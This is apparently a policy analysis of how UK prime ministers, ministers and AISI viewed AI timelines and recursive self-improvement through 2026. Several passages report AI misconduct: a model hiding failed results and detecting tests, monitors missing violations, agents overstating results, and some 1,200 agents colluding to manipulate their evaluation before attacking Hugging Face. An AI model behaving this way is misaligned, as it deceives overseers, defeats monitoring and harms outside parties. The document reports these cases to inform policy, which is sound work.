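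The letter's evidence on acceleration came largely from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) and *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), from the German website ai-monitor, give the most detail. At the start of 2026, the average OpenAI researcher directed about half an eight-hour day of work by AI agents for each day of their own, and this had since risen to almost six eight-hour days. The agents completed nearly half of their longer research tasks, those taking several hours, without human help. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding company shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

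OpenAI's figures measure how much work agents do, and the company's progress may not have risen by the same factor. Agents can spend days on experiments that no researcher would have thought worth running, and a large bill may partly reflect failed attempts. The most relevant evidence was an estimate from METR, based on internal company data, that models were improving about twice as fast as before. The letter also repeated AISI's finding that the doubling time for cyber tasks had shortened, as Woollacott reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). That finding is consistent with an acceleration, but it can't show that research by AI caused it. AISI also found that larger token allowances make the trend steeper.

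De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also said they knew of no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe.

They supported this with tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of runs that someone was testing it. When AISI had it check records of another model's behaviour for known safety violations, it missed 19% of them. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. It may have missed more because the reasoning contained plausible excuses that it accepted. The result is bad news for companies that hope to use AIs to supervise thousands of other AIs doing research.

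According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor had flagged around 100,000 of their records as suspicious, and people had looked at about 50 of those. The letter also described an incident in July when some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

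In the letter, AISI feared that AI systems could do more and more of AI development, and that this work could speed up, while people became less able to monitor those systems. It therefore believed that AI could, on its current course, advance faster than the ability to control it, though it "remain[ed] highly uncertain". The 2023 discussion paper had warned that there might be less time to prepare, and by 2026 AISI could identify specific safeguards that were already falling behind.

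The passages that Burnham read out and the press accounts of the letter give no date or probability for recursive self-improvement. "In recent months" describes how fast the prospect has approached, but not how far away it still is. "On the current course" makes the warning conditional, so events would not prove AISI wrong if companies or governments changed course. In both respects the letter resembles AISI's *Trends Report* of 2025, which called AGI "plausible" in the coming years. Unlike the report, the letter was written to a prime minister and concerned something AISI thought had already begun.

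There is a good argument for leaving out a date, because AISI's main worry is the gap between progress and oversight, which could become dangerous while people still did much of the research. A date for full automation might have encouraged ministers to think they had until then. But a prime minister deciding whether to put political effort into AI this year or in 2029 needs some idea of the timing. AISI could have given a wide range, as GO-Science did when it reported its experts' views on AGI.

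### Burnham's tipping point

The Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees, questioned Burnham on 30 November. Byrne told him that the urgent debate of the past month had been about companies starting to use AI to improve AI without human involvement. Burnham replied that he wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI" and read from the letter.

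In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham drew on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies to say that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involved little or no human input. He called this a tipping point, at which AI could improve itself in ways people couldn't fully understand or be sure of controlling. He had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, by then the chair of Google DeepMind, how worried they were about the pace of progress. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days.

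Burnham used the phrase "tipping point" in at least two senses. In his office's account, it means the start of self-improvement, which still lies ahead. But ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, uses it for harm in general, quoting him telling the committee that AI was already at the tipping point where it could become a technology that "creates significant harm". The press reported both senses. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported that AI could soon reach a point where it improves itself, while Lynch and Corbett (2026), in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, described a point where AI does more harm than good. The first sense is the better guide to the prime minister's timeline because only it names a level of capability, though it has no date.

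Some of the doubt in AISI's letter did not reach the headlines. Burnham read the committee both passages in which AISI called itself or the future highly uncertain. But in the statement his office prepared for quotation, he said without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He balanced this by telling MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

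His office also wrote that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That is not literally true, because some of the experts GO-Science consulted in 2023 expected AGI by 2025, which is more than had happened by late 2026. It is a much fairer description of what the government had expected. In June 2026, AI automated AI research in only one of the government's five scenarios, but five months later the prime minister thought the world might be approaching that point. Progress was also faster than some people known for very early forecasts had predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that the acceleration was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

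Burnham linked the warning to a cyberattack, which he said AI tools had enabled, that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. He added that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such attacks are a reason to worry about what criminals can do with existing AI, but they are not evidence that AI is close to improving itself, and they do not make AISI's letter more serious.

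The commitments Burnham made alongside the warning are the strongest sign that he believed it. He announced a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with a proposed "Manchester Compact" on safety. That evening his office published his *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). A prime minister's time is scarce, and he was unlikely to give it to a problem he expected to matter only in the 2030s.

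### Whether the warning is right

AISI thought there was evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. It also thought that AI might one day do this research without people, but the evidence for that is considerably weaker.

METR published its estimate of the acceleration on 5 November, after an investigation inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Two years of progress at the old pace would therefore take about one year, with a range of eight to 18 months. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

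Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared this result with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

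Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision, but much of the speed-up may come from the other 74%, because engineers also use Claude for work that they lead themselves. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), not twice as fast. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it also depends on what those models count as leading. The rise from under 1% in six months is more informative than the 26% itself, because a generous definition would have inflated the figure for February too.

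The best evidence against the second claim comes from Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could carry out a research project from beginning to end. They asked models to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen that method and could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up.

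These results are compatible with the 26%. A research assistant who never has an original idea can still make a laboratory much faster by writing its code and running its experiments. Epoch AI tested choosing a research direction and recognising when it has failed, which people at AI companies still do. As long as AI is poor at these tasks, it can speed up research but cannot take it over.

If AI systems doing research report failures as successes, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's tests, the companies using them will find them harder to control. But this would also slow self-improvement, because the systems would waste time and computing power on ideas that don't work.

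Epoch AI's result also has limits. It rests on a single invention, and a company would spend far more than a few thousand dollars on a promising method. The models tested are no longer the best available. Epoch AI also tried two newer models. They did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already included the method. Testing for originality will get harder, because each new model is trained on more of the research that a tester might ask it to rediscover.

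Departments should plan on the assumption that AI is already speeding up AI research, by a factor that is uncertain but probably closer to two than to one. They should also treat AI research done without people as a serious possibility, but the evidence as of late 2026 is too weak to plan for it happening in any particular year.

### Reactions from experts and politicians

GovAI reported that some experts thought AI research could be fully automated within the next few years. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She presented compounding as an assumption, and the table of invented numbers above shows how much the result depends on it. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and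 called for a pause until safety had improved.

In an open letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw "a real risk" that progress would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. AISI's position was therefore more moderate than that of many people who build the technology, and considerably more moderate than Christiano's.

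Sceptics mainly questioned the evidence and the motives behind it. In September, before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued against a sudden take-off in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. After the report came out, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned it and had removed what METR considered its most useful evidence, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which is easier when a company's product seems close to improving itself.

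This is the conflict of interest that GO-Science identified in 2023, and Salvaggio is right that outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case. That is a reason to give more weight to the lower end of METR's range, but a weaker reason to dismiss the acceleration altogether. Companies that exaggerate in a prospectus risk being sued by their investors, and AISI's cyber results show faster progress in tests the government ran itself.

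Experts had already tried to work out what evidence would settle these disputes. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a July 2025 workshop whose participants disagreed about how far automation could go. CSET used the discussion to identify the assumptions behind each view and the new evidence that could test them. AISI's primer took up the same task, setting out what governments and the public would need to know to keep track of automation. Most of that information is held by a handful of companies, almost all of them American.

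Burnham's warning met with some approval in Parliament. Byrne wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of the principles in a report on AI safety that Byrne and his colleagues had published two weeks earlier. ABC News contrasted Burnham's position with that of Donald Trump, who had made beating China in AI a priority and had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The American counterpart to AISI receives about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget. AISI's warning applies "on the current course", and the US government, which has the most power to change that course, had shown little interest in doing so.

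## What prime ministers and AI ministers have said about timing

Burnham's warning of 30 November 2026 gave no date, which was typical. Since 2023, prime ministers and AI ministers have often said that AI is advancing quickly and will have large effects, but they have seldom said when it will reach a particular level of capability. Their statements still deserve close attention because, unlike advisers' papers, they can bind the government.

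### How to read a minister's words

Ministers who talk about AI usually want something from the audience, such as investment from business leaders or trust from anxious voters. Officials draft most speeches and nearly all written answers, and other departments may ask for changes. The final wording shows what the government was willing to say in public, which may differ from what the minister thinks.

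Ministers have good reasons to avoid specific dates. If a technology secretary said that AGI would probably arrive by 2030, journalists would ask what the government was doing about jobs before then. Opponents would quote the date for years if it proved wrong, and a correct prediction would earn little credit. A minister who privately expected AGI in 2029 might therefore give the same vague answer as one who had no idea, so the lack of a date is weak evidence that ministers have none in mind.

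A remark that works against the speaker's purpose is more revealing than one that serves it, so an admission of ignorance from a minister launching a growth plan counts for more than a promise of prosperity. Answers to unexpected questions are more revealing than speeches because they are harder to polish. A claim that a minister repeats to different audiences over several months is more likely to be a real belief than a phrase used once.

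### Sunak in October 2023

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told an audience at the Royal Society that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He linked this danger to superintelligence and quoted the statement in which hundreds of AI experts had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he said that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" it "right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen.

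"Right now" is the only part of this passage about timing. It excludes the immediate future but is compatible with superintelligence in 2033, in 2070 or never. Sunak also chose carefully from the papers his government published that day, mentioning the experts who thought loss of control would never happen but not the people at frontier laboratories who thought AGI possible by 2033.

That choice suited a speech meant to reassure, in which he used the phrase "peace of mind" three times. He also told listeners that the reports contained a "stark warning" and that leaders had to take the developers' own fears seriously, so it would be unfair to conclude that he was hiding a shorter timeline. He had reasons to raise the subject, since he was about to host a summit on AI safety and thought that a reputation for safe AI would bring jobs to Britain. The speech shows that he considered the risk serious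 enough to justify a new institute, but not when he thought it might become real.

Sunak was more definite about the direction of progress. He called the speed of AI development breathtaking, expected each new wave of AI to be more advanced than the last, and thought nothing in the foreseeable future would be more transformative. In the accompanying press release, the UK government also said it expected rapid progress to continue "in the coming years".

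Sunak also said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His government kept to this position in its February 2024 response to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper. It accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, but only once the risks were better understood, and it set no date for this. The policy is weak evidence that Sunak expected dangerous AI to be more than two years away. Waiting would have been hard to defend if he had expected it sooner, but he also opposed early regulation on principle.

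Peers were more specific that month. In its report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not appear within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. If the committee used "highly likely" as intelligence analysts do, it was allowing a 10% to 20% chance that such risks would appear by 2034. The forecast came from a parliamentary committee and did not commit ministers.

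### Starmer and Kyle in 2025

When Keir Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, he predicted that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers" and admitted there would be "teething problems" (PoliticsHome's *Tech Secretary Says He Will Take The Flak* (2025)). The superpower prediction was about Britain's rank among countries and could come true whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2060, so it doesn't show how fast Starmer thought AI would improve.

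In an interview with PoliticsHome that week, Peter Kyle, his technology secretary, was asked about the threat to jobs. He said it was very hard to see "more than a year or 18 months out", which from January 2025 meant July 2026 at the latest, which industries or parts of the country AI would disrupt. He probably meant it, because he was promoting a plan to raise living standards and it did not help him to admit that the government couldn't tell who would lose out. His remark still doesn't give a timeline for AI itself. Disruption depends on how quickly employers adopt AI as well as on what AI can do, and Kyle may have been unsure mainly about employers.

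In the same interview he predicted that by the next general election, which must take place by August 2029, people would be much more aware of AI and of how it affected the services they used. This is a modest claim about government websites and hospitals, and it could come true even if AI did not improve.

On 10 September 2025, an MP questioning Kyle's successor in the Commons said Kyle had warned that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic, and complained that he had nevertheless failed to legislate, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. As the MP reported it, the warning gave no date, so it does not show when Kyle expected such a loss of control, or whether he expected it at all. A week earlier, in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025*, Kyle (2025) had described an economy in which AI benefited everyone and wealth spread beyond the capital.

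Liz Kendall, who had just replaced Kyle, told the MP that it was "early days in this job" and that she would act wherever necessary. New ministers often answer this way, and her reply doesn't indicate what she expected.

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the director-general of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. The Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath later quoted the warning in the House of Lords, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduced. The passage Hunt quoted doesn't say when these risks might arise. MI5 spends most of its time on terrorists and foreign spies, so McCallum had no obvious need to discuss AI escaping human control. That he did so suggests the security services already thought the possibility worth their attention.

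### Nine days in January 2026

Ministers spoke about the future of AI four times between 21 and 29 January 2026. The statements were so close together that new evidence is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

On 21 January Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, wrote in reply to a written question about AGI that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about it but that "the possibility of its development must be taken seriously" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He did not say how likely or how near it was. In March he took a similar line on loss of control. Asked how his department defined the term, he said that many experts took the possibility seriously, which did not commit him to agreeing with them (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

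Five days after the answer on AGI, Lord Hunt asked about superintelligence in the Lords. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in both the technology and business departments, replied that people still debated how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it. When another peer asked about the economic risks, she said AISI had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the previous 18 months, "with continued growth almost certain" (Westminster Brief).

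"Almost certain" means at least 95% on the intelligence analysts' yardstick. AISI had told readers not to treat its *Trends Report* as a forecast, so Lloyd sounded more confident about the future than the institute had been. But her claim was weak, because even a small improvement over the next year would make it true. She predicted improvement but not its speed, so her claim is consistent with AGI in 2028 or in 2050.

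Kendall gave her first speech on AI as technology secretary on 28 January, at Bloomberg's London offices. In *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) called this a "defining moment" for Britain. She argued that AI was already the engine of economic and military power and that the country was in "a race for the future".

The next day the Lords debated whether the government should seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer and engineer, described a five-level scale from Google DeepMind that runs from AI comparable to an unskilled person to AI that outperforms everyone. He said general-purpose AI was still on the lowest level, but the next generation of frontier models would probably reach the second, which he counted as AGI. He could expect AGI so soon because he set a low bar for it. He thought superintelligence was much further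 off, and said experts disagreed widely about it.

Lloyd did not take up his forecast. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), another website that republishes debates, she said "we cannot be sure how AI will develop" over the next five, 10 or 20 years. This is the clearest refusal to predict in any of these exchanges. She closed by describing AI as a driver of national renewal.

Lloyd's two answers are consistent, since she could be sure that AI will improve but unsure how far. The contrast between her debate and Kendall's speech has more to do with audience. Kendall told people in business that there was no time to lose, while Lloyd told peers who wanted a moratorium that the future was too uncertain to predict. A short timeline would strengthen the case for investing quickly but also the case for stopping, and the government wanted only the investment.

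The House of Lords Library, whose staff are politically neutral, also said in a briefing that experts disagreed about "when, if ever" active loss of control would become a significant risk. So although Lloyd's uncertainty was convenient for the government, it accurately reflected expert opinion.

### Narayan on extinction, from July to December

In July 2026, when Narayan was still a junior minister, he gave the Business and Trade Committee a rough likelihood for an extreme outcome from AI (transcript in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Charlie Maynard, a committee member, read out a line from GO-Science's new scenarios saying that without government intervention AI could cause "potentially even existential harms". Narayan answered that this was "a pretty low-probability scenario", but that he took it very seriously because the impact would be so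 great.

GO-Science had deliberately given its scenarios no probabilities, so Narayan went slightly further than the scientists when he called the chance of an existential disaster "pretty low". That could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand, and he did not say whether he meant the chance by 2030 or ever. An existential disaster is also much less likely than the advanced AI that might cause one, so his answer does not imply that he thought AGI or a take-off improbable.

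Later in the same hearing Justin Madders, another MP, asked whether the business department favoured one of the five scenarios. The question came close to asking which future the government expected, but Blair McDougall, a business minister, did not answer it. He said his priority was to attract investment, and left the regulation of AI to Narayan. He had been more forthcoming about speed, saying that if a business got to grips with AI that week, a new model would overturn its understanding within a couple of months.

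At the hearing, Narayan asked the committee to forgive him for concentrating on "a diagnosis of the present, rather than on a forecast of the future". He was answering a question about how Britain's economic strategy for AI should change under a new prime minister, who would take office 12 days later. A junior minister would naturally avoid that question. His reply could easily be misused as evidence of his views on AGI, which it did not address.

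In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, posted a warning on X that drew 175 million views by the end of the month. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, summarised this as an extinction-level event that could happen "in the next decade", which changes the date from about 2030 to about 2036. Ahmed asked Narayan about the claim at the Labour Party conference. Narayan said governments had to take such warnings from people in laboratories seriously, and that the risks had "only grown". But he was "much more focused on risks today", especially in cybersecurity, and thought the logical steps from these to an existential threat were "quite significant and severe". He did not say whether he thought 2030 was too early.

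By 2 December Narayan's emphasis had changed. Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction from the technology*, reported that he had suggested he was worried about the possibility. This does not contradict what he said in July, because people can reasonably worry about unlikely disasters. The change might reflect new evidence, such as AISI's letter on self-improving AI. But Burnham had read from that letter to MPs two days earlier, and ministers are expected to support the prime minister's position in public, so Narayan's worry isn't independent confirmation of Burnham's, though it may well be sincere.

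### "Doomerism" and the "age of super intelligence"

Two of Narayan's statements from October 2026 seem hard to reconcile. On 1 October he complained of too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster, and said the government must find a middle ground between that and "boomerism", or excessive optimism (PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026)). Eleven days later, at Imperial College London, he spoke of crossing the threshold into the age of superintelligence.

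The statements are compatible, because doomerism is a view about outcomes, and somebody could expect superintelligence next year and still be confident that people will stay in charge of it. The rest of the speech has something of that attitude. Narayan wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge", and compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors to protect children working in thousands of mills. He said the inspectorate was a modest start, but it established that the state must protect those harmed by new technology.

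The phrase is hard to take literally. If superintelligence in the usual sense were about to arrive, it would be strange to spend September mainly concerned with existing cyber risks, and even stranger to plan a response around inspectors and a G20 meeting a year later. The technology of October 2026 did not fit the phrase either, since a month later the best model still failed more than half the projects in a test of ordinary freelance work.

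It is much more likely that Narayan used "super intelligence" loosely, to mean very powerful AI. In the official transcript, the phrase appears in its own sentence, between a line about a technological revolution and one about the importance of present choices. He did not define it, or return to it when he set out what the government would do about AI's risks. The occasion also favoured grand language, because he was explaining why AI deserved a seat in cabinet and perhaps new laws. At the start of October he had been warning colleagues against panic, which called for a calmer tone.

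The two statements are therefore compatible only if the second is not read as evidence of a timeline. Anyone who quotes the phrase to show that the British government believed superintelligence had arrived would be relying on one undefined term in a speech.

A less striking prediction from the same speech was more specific. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan called it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent one on Australian healthcare. This can be compared with the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions about six weeks later, although it is debatable whether that attack was as serious as the Australian breach. Ministers seem readier to commit themselves on cyberattacks than on AGI, probably because attacks are familiar and AISI has measured the relevant AI abilities.

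### Kendall after the technology department

Liz Kendall made the most explicit reference to a near date for superintelligence in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), an essay published in her personal newsletter on 30 November 2026, the day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee. By then the department she had led no longer existed. She signed the essay only as an MP and mostly addressed the government from outside. She wrote that AI had not so far been a top priority for the government, a criticism that collective responsibility would normally stop a serving minister from publishing. The essay shows what a recent technology secretary thought worth telling the public, but it does not commit anyone else to her views.

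Kendall wrote that some AI experts believed recursive self-improvement and superintelligence would happen "in the next few years if not before". Taken literally, "before" means within months. She attributed the belief to the experts and called the path of AI uncertain, so she did not adopt the date as her own. She also treated the two developments as one by describing superintelligence as AI that improves itself at an increasing rate, although recursive self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence.

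In her recommendations, she supported Burnham's plan to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency but argued that the world could not wait until November 2027 for significant progress. She also thought that the effect on jobs was "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern", so she seems to have expected disruption to employment while treating superintelligence within a few years as a possibility to prepare for.

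Ten months earlier, as technology secretary, Kendall had spoken of a race that Britain could win. Leaving the department may have given her more freedom to speak, but the evidence had also changed. By late November, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research, and Coxon's warning had reached an enormous audience. Burnham, the serving prime minister, warned about self-improving AI within hours of Kendall, so the new evidence probably explains more of her change in tone than her departure does.

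### Dates, directions and refusals

The table sorts the main statements by type. A direction says where AI is heading without saying when it will get there.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, October 2023 | Loss of control is not worth losing sleep over "right now" | A loose date: not in the immediate future |
| Sunak, October 2023 | Each wave of AI will be more advanced than the last | Direction |
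| Starmer, January 2025 | Britain will be an AI superpower | Direction, for Britain only |
| Kyle, January 2025 | It is hard to see which jobs AI will disrupt beyond 18 months | Refusal to predict |
| Narayan, 21 January 2026 | AGI is uncertain but a serious possibility | Refusal to predict |
| Lloyd, 26 January 2026 | Continued growth in capabilities is almost certain | Direction |
| Lloyd, 29 January 2026 | Nobody can be sure how AI will develop over 5, 10 or 20 years | Refusal to predict |
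| Narayan, July 2026 | Existential risk has a pretty low probability | A likelihood without a date |
| Narayan, 12 October 2026 | We are crossing into the age of superintelligence | A date (now) if taken literally, otherwise a direction |
| Kendall, 30 November 2026, as an MP | Some experts expect superintelligence within a few years | A date that belongs to other people |

None of these is a minister's own forecast of the year AI will reach a defined level. The same ministers did set dates for things they hoped to influence. In July 2026 Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that he did not want Britain to still be building data centres with foreign chips in three to five years. Kyle used the next election as a deadline for better public services. They could date these aims because the government would have some control over the result, whereas AGI's arrival depends mostly on companies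 abroad.

Ministers' public statements became more urgent between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Sunak told people not to lose sleep over losing control of AI. Three years later, both Burnham and his AI minister said publicly that they were worried. They were speaking to different audiences after different events, so we can't tell from the change in tone how many years, if any, their timelines shortened. But the change is hard to explain by audience alone, because Burnham chose to warn the public even though he had as much reason as Sunak to reassure them.

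## What growth plans, spending and delayed legislation imply

Money and parliamentary time are scarce, so how a government uses them can be better evidence of what it expects from AI than what ministers say about it. In early 2025 Keir Starmer's government adopted a plan to make Britain richer through AI and removed the word "safety" from the name of its testing institute. It also delayed its promised law on the most powerful models. The documents of the period show neither that ministers had stopped expecting AI to become very powerful soon nor that they had short timelines.

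### The Action Plan and its one date

Peter Kyle asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan soon after Labour won the July 2024 election. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it on 13 January 2025 as an independent report, so its expectations are those of an adviser. But Starmer endorsed it the same day and promised to take its recommendations forward, which gives it more authority than GO-Science's scenarios.

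Clifford wrote that nobody could be certain what AI would look like in ten years, but that "experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue". The frontier models of 2024 had used 10,000 times as much computing power in training as those of 2019, and he thought similar growth was likely by 2029. If progress continued at that rate, he expected AI to be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" by 2029.

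This is the closest Clifford came to a timeline, but it gives a date for AI's effects, not for a level of capability. For example, AI could dominate national security because it was extremely good at hacking, while still being poor at most office work. The Plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

Clifford's case for investing did not depend on his forecast. He called investment an "asymmetric bet" because the risks of investing too little were much greater than those of investing too much. If progress slowed, he argued, Britain would still benefit from using existing AI and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continued, Britain would have a stake in the technology and some influence over it.

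Suppose, with invented numbers, that a £2 billion programme is worth £3 billion if AI progress slows and £30 billion if it continues. A government should pay for the programme whether it puts the chance of continued progress at 5% or 95%. Starmer's acceptance of the Plan is therefore weak evidence of which outcome he expected.

### Computing power for 2030

Clifford's most concrete target was to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least 20-fold by 2030. The government agreed. In July 2025, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* set out a rise in capacity from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second. The expansion would cost more than £1 billion, out of up to £2 billion for public computing.

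The target looks small compared with the growth that Clifford and officials expected in AI's computing needs. In a footnote to the Plan, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Clifford assumed these needs would keep growing fourfold each year, or about 1,000-fold in five years. DSIT expected demand at the frontier to grow even faster.

| Quantity | Expected or planned growth to about 2030 |
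|---|---|
| Public computing power for AI research | 20 times |
| AI's computing needs, at Clifford's rate of four times a year | About 1,000 times |
| Demand for computing power at the frontier of AI, according to DSIT | 10,000 times |
| Data centre capacity that Britain needs, according to DSIT | At least 3 times |

Clifford wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still". By these figures it would fall behind, with public computing power shrinking 50-fold relative to AI's general needs and 500-fold relative to demand at the frontier.

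The gap more likely means that officials never intended to compete at the frontier than that they disbelieved their own growth figures. Clifford expected publicly controlled computing to be the smallest part of the country's supply, and the roadmap noted that the largest cloud companies had committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone. No plausible British budget could match that, whatever ministers thought about timelines.

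The data centre forecast is more informative. DSIT expected Britain to need at least 6 gigawatts of capacity suitable for AI by 2030, but said demand could be significantly higher if AI's capabilities and adoption accelerated. Its baseline therefore assumed fast, steady growth, and officials treated something like a take-off as an extra possibility.

In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that it had met 38 of the Plan's 50 commitments. It had designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get easier planning permission and better access to power, and reported £28.2 billion of resulting investment. Starmer wrote in his foreword that AI was progressing "at extraordinary speed", but the update's targets were for the government's own actions, such as helping to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030.

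### From safety to security

Kyle announced AISI's new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its scientists worked on the most serious risks and did not decide what counted as bias or look into freedom of speech.

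Some of the work did change. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry, Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

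Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's researchers continued to study how AI could undermine human control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that his department would deal with bias through other programmes.

Critics thought more than the name had changed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the decision could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He had a point, because Sunak had set up the AI Safety Institute to examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025)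 feared instead that superficial checks in the name of security would let AI into military use before it was ready.

Rachovitsa (2025) argued in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain had turned away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities, and that its institute, AISI, now focused only on security risks. The second claim is too strong, because AISI's letter to Burnham in November 2026 was largely about models that do not act as their developers intend, which is a central concern of AI safety.

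Some people who wanted faster AI adoption were disappointed for the opposite reason. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks when it could have created an "AI Solutions Institute". Brad Carson, president of an American advocacy group, was more relaxed. He said that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", as quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

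AISI's renaming is poor evidence that ministers expected slow progress. AISI stopped working on bias, which existing AI already causes, but kept working on the risks that grow as AI becomes more capable. A government that thought progress would soon stall would have had more reason to do the reverse. In the Munich speech, Kyle also said it was "almost certain" that AI's most dangerous capabilities would continue to improve, and gave the warning about losing control of AGI that an MP later quoted to his successor.

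### The law that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. By early 2025 the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) thought progress had stalled.

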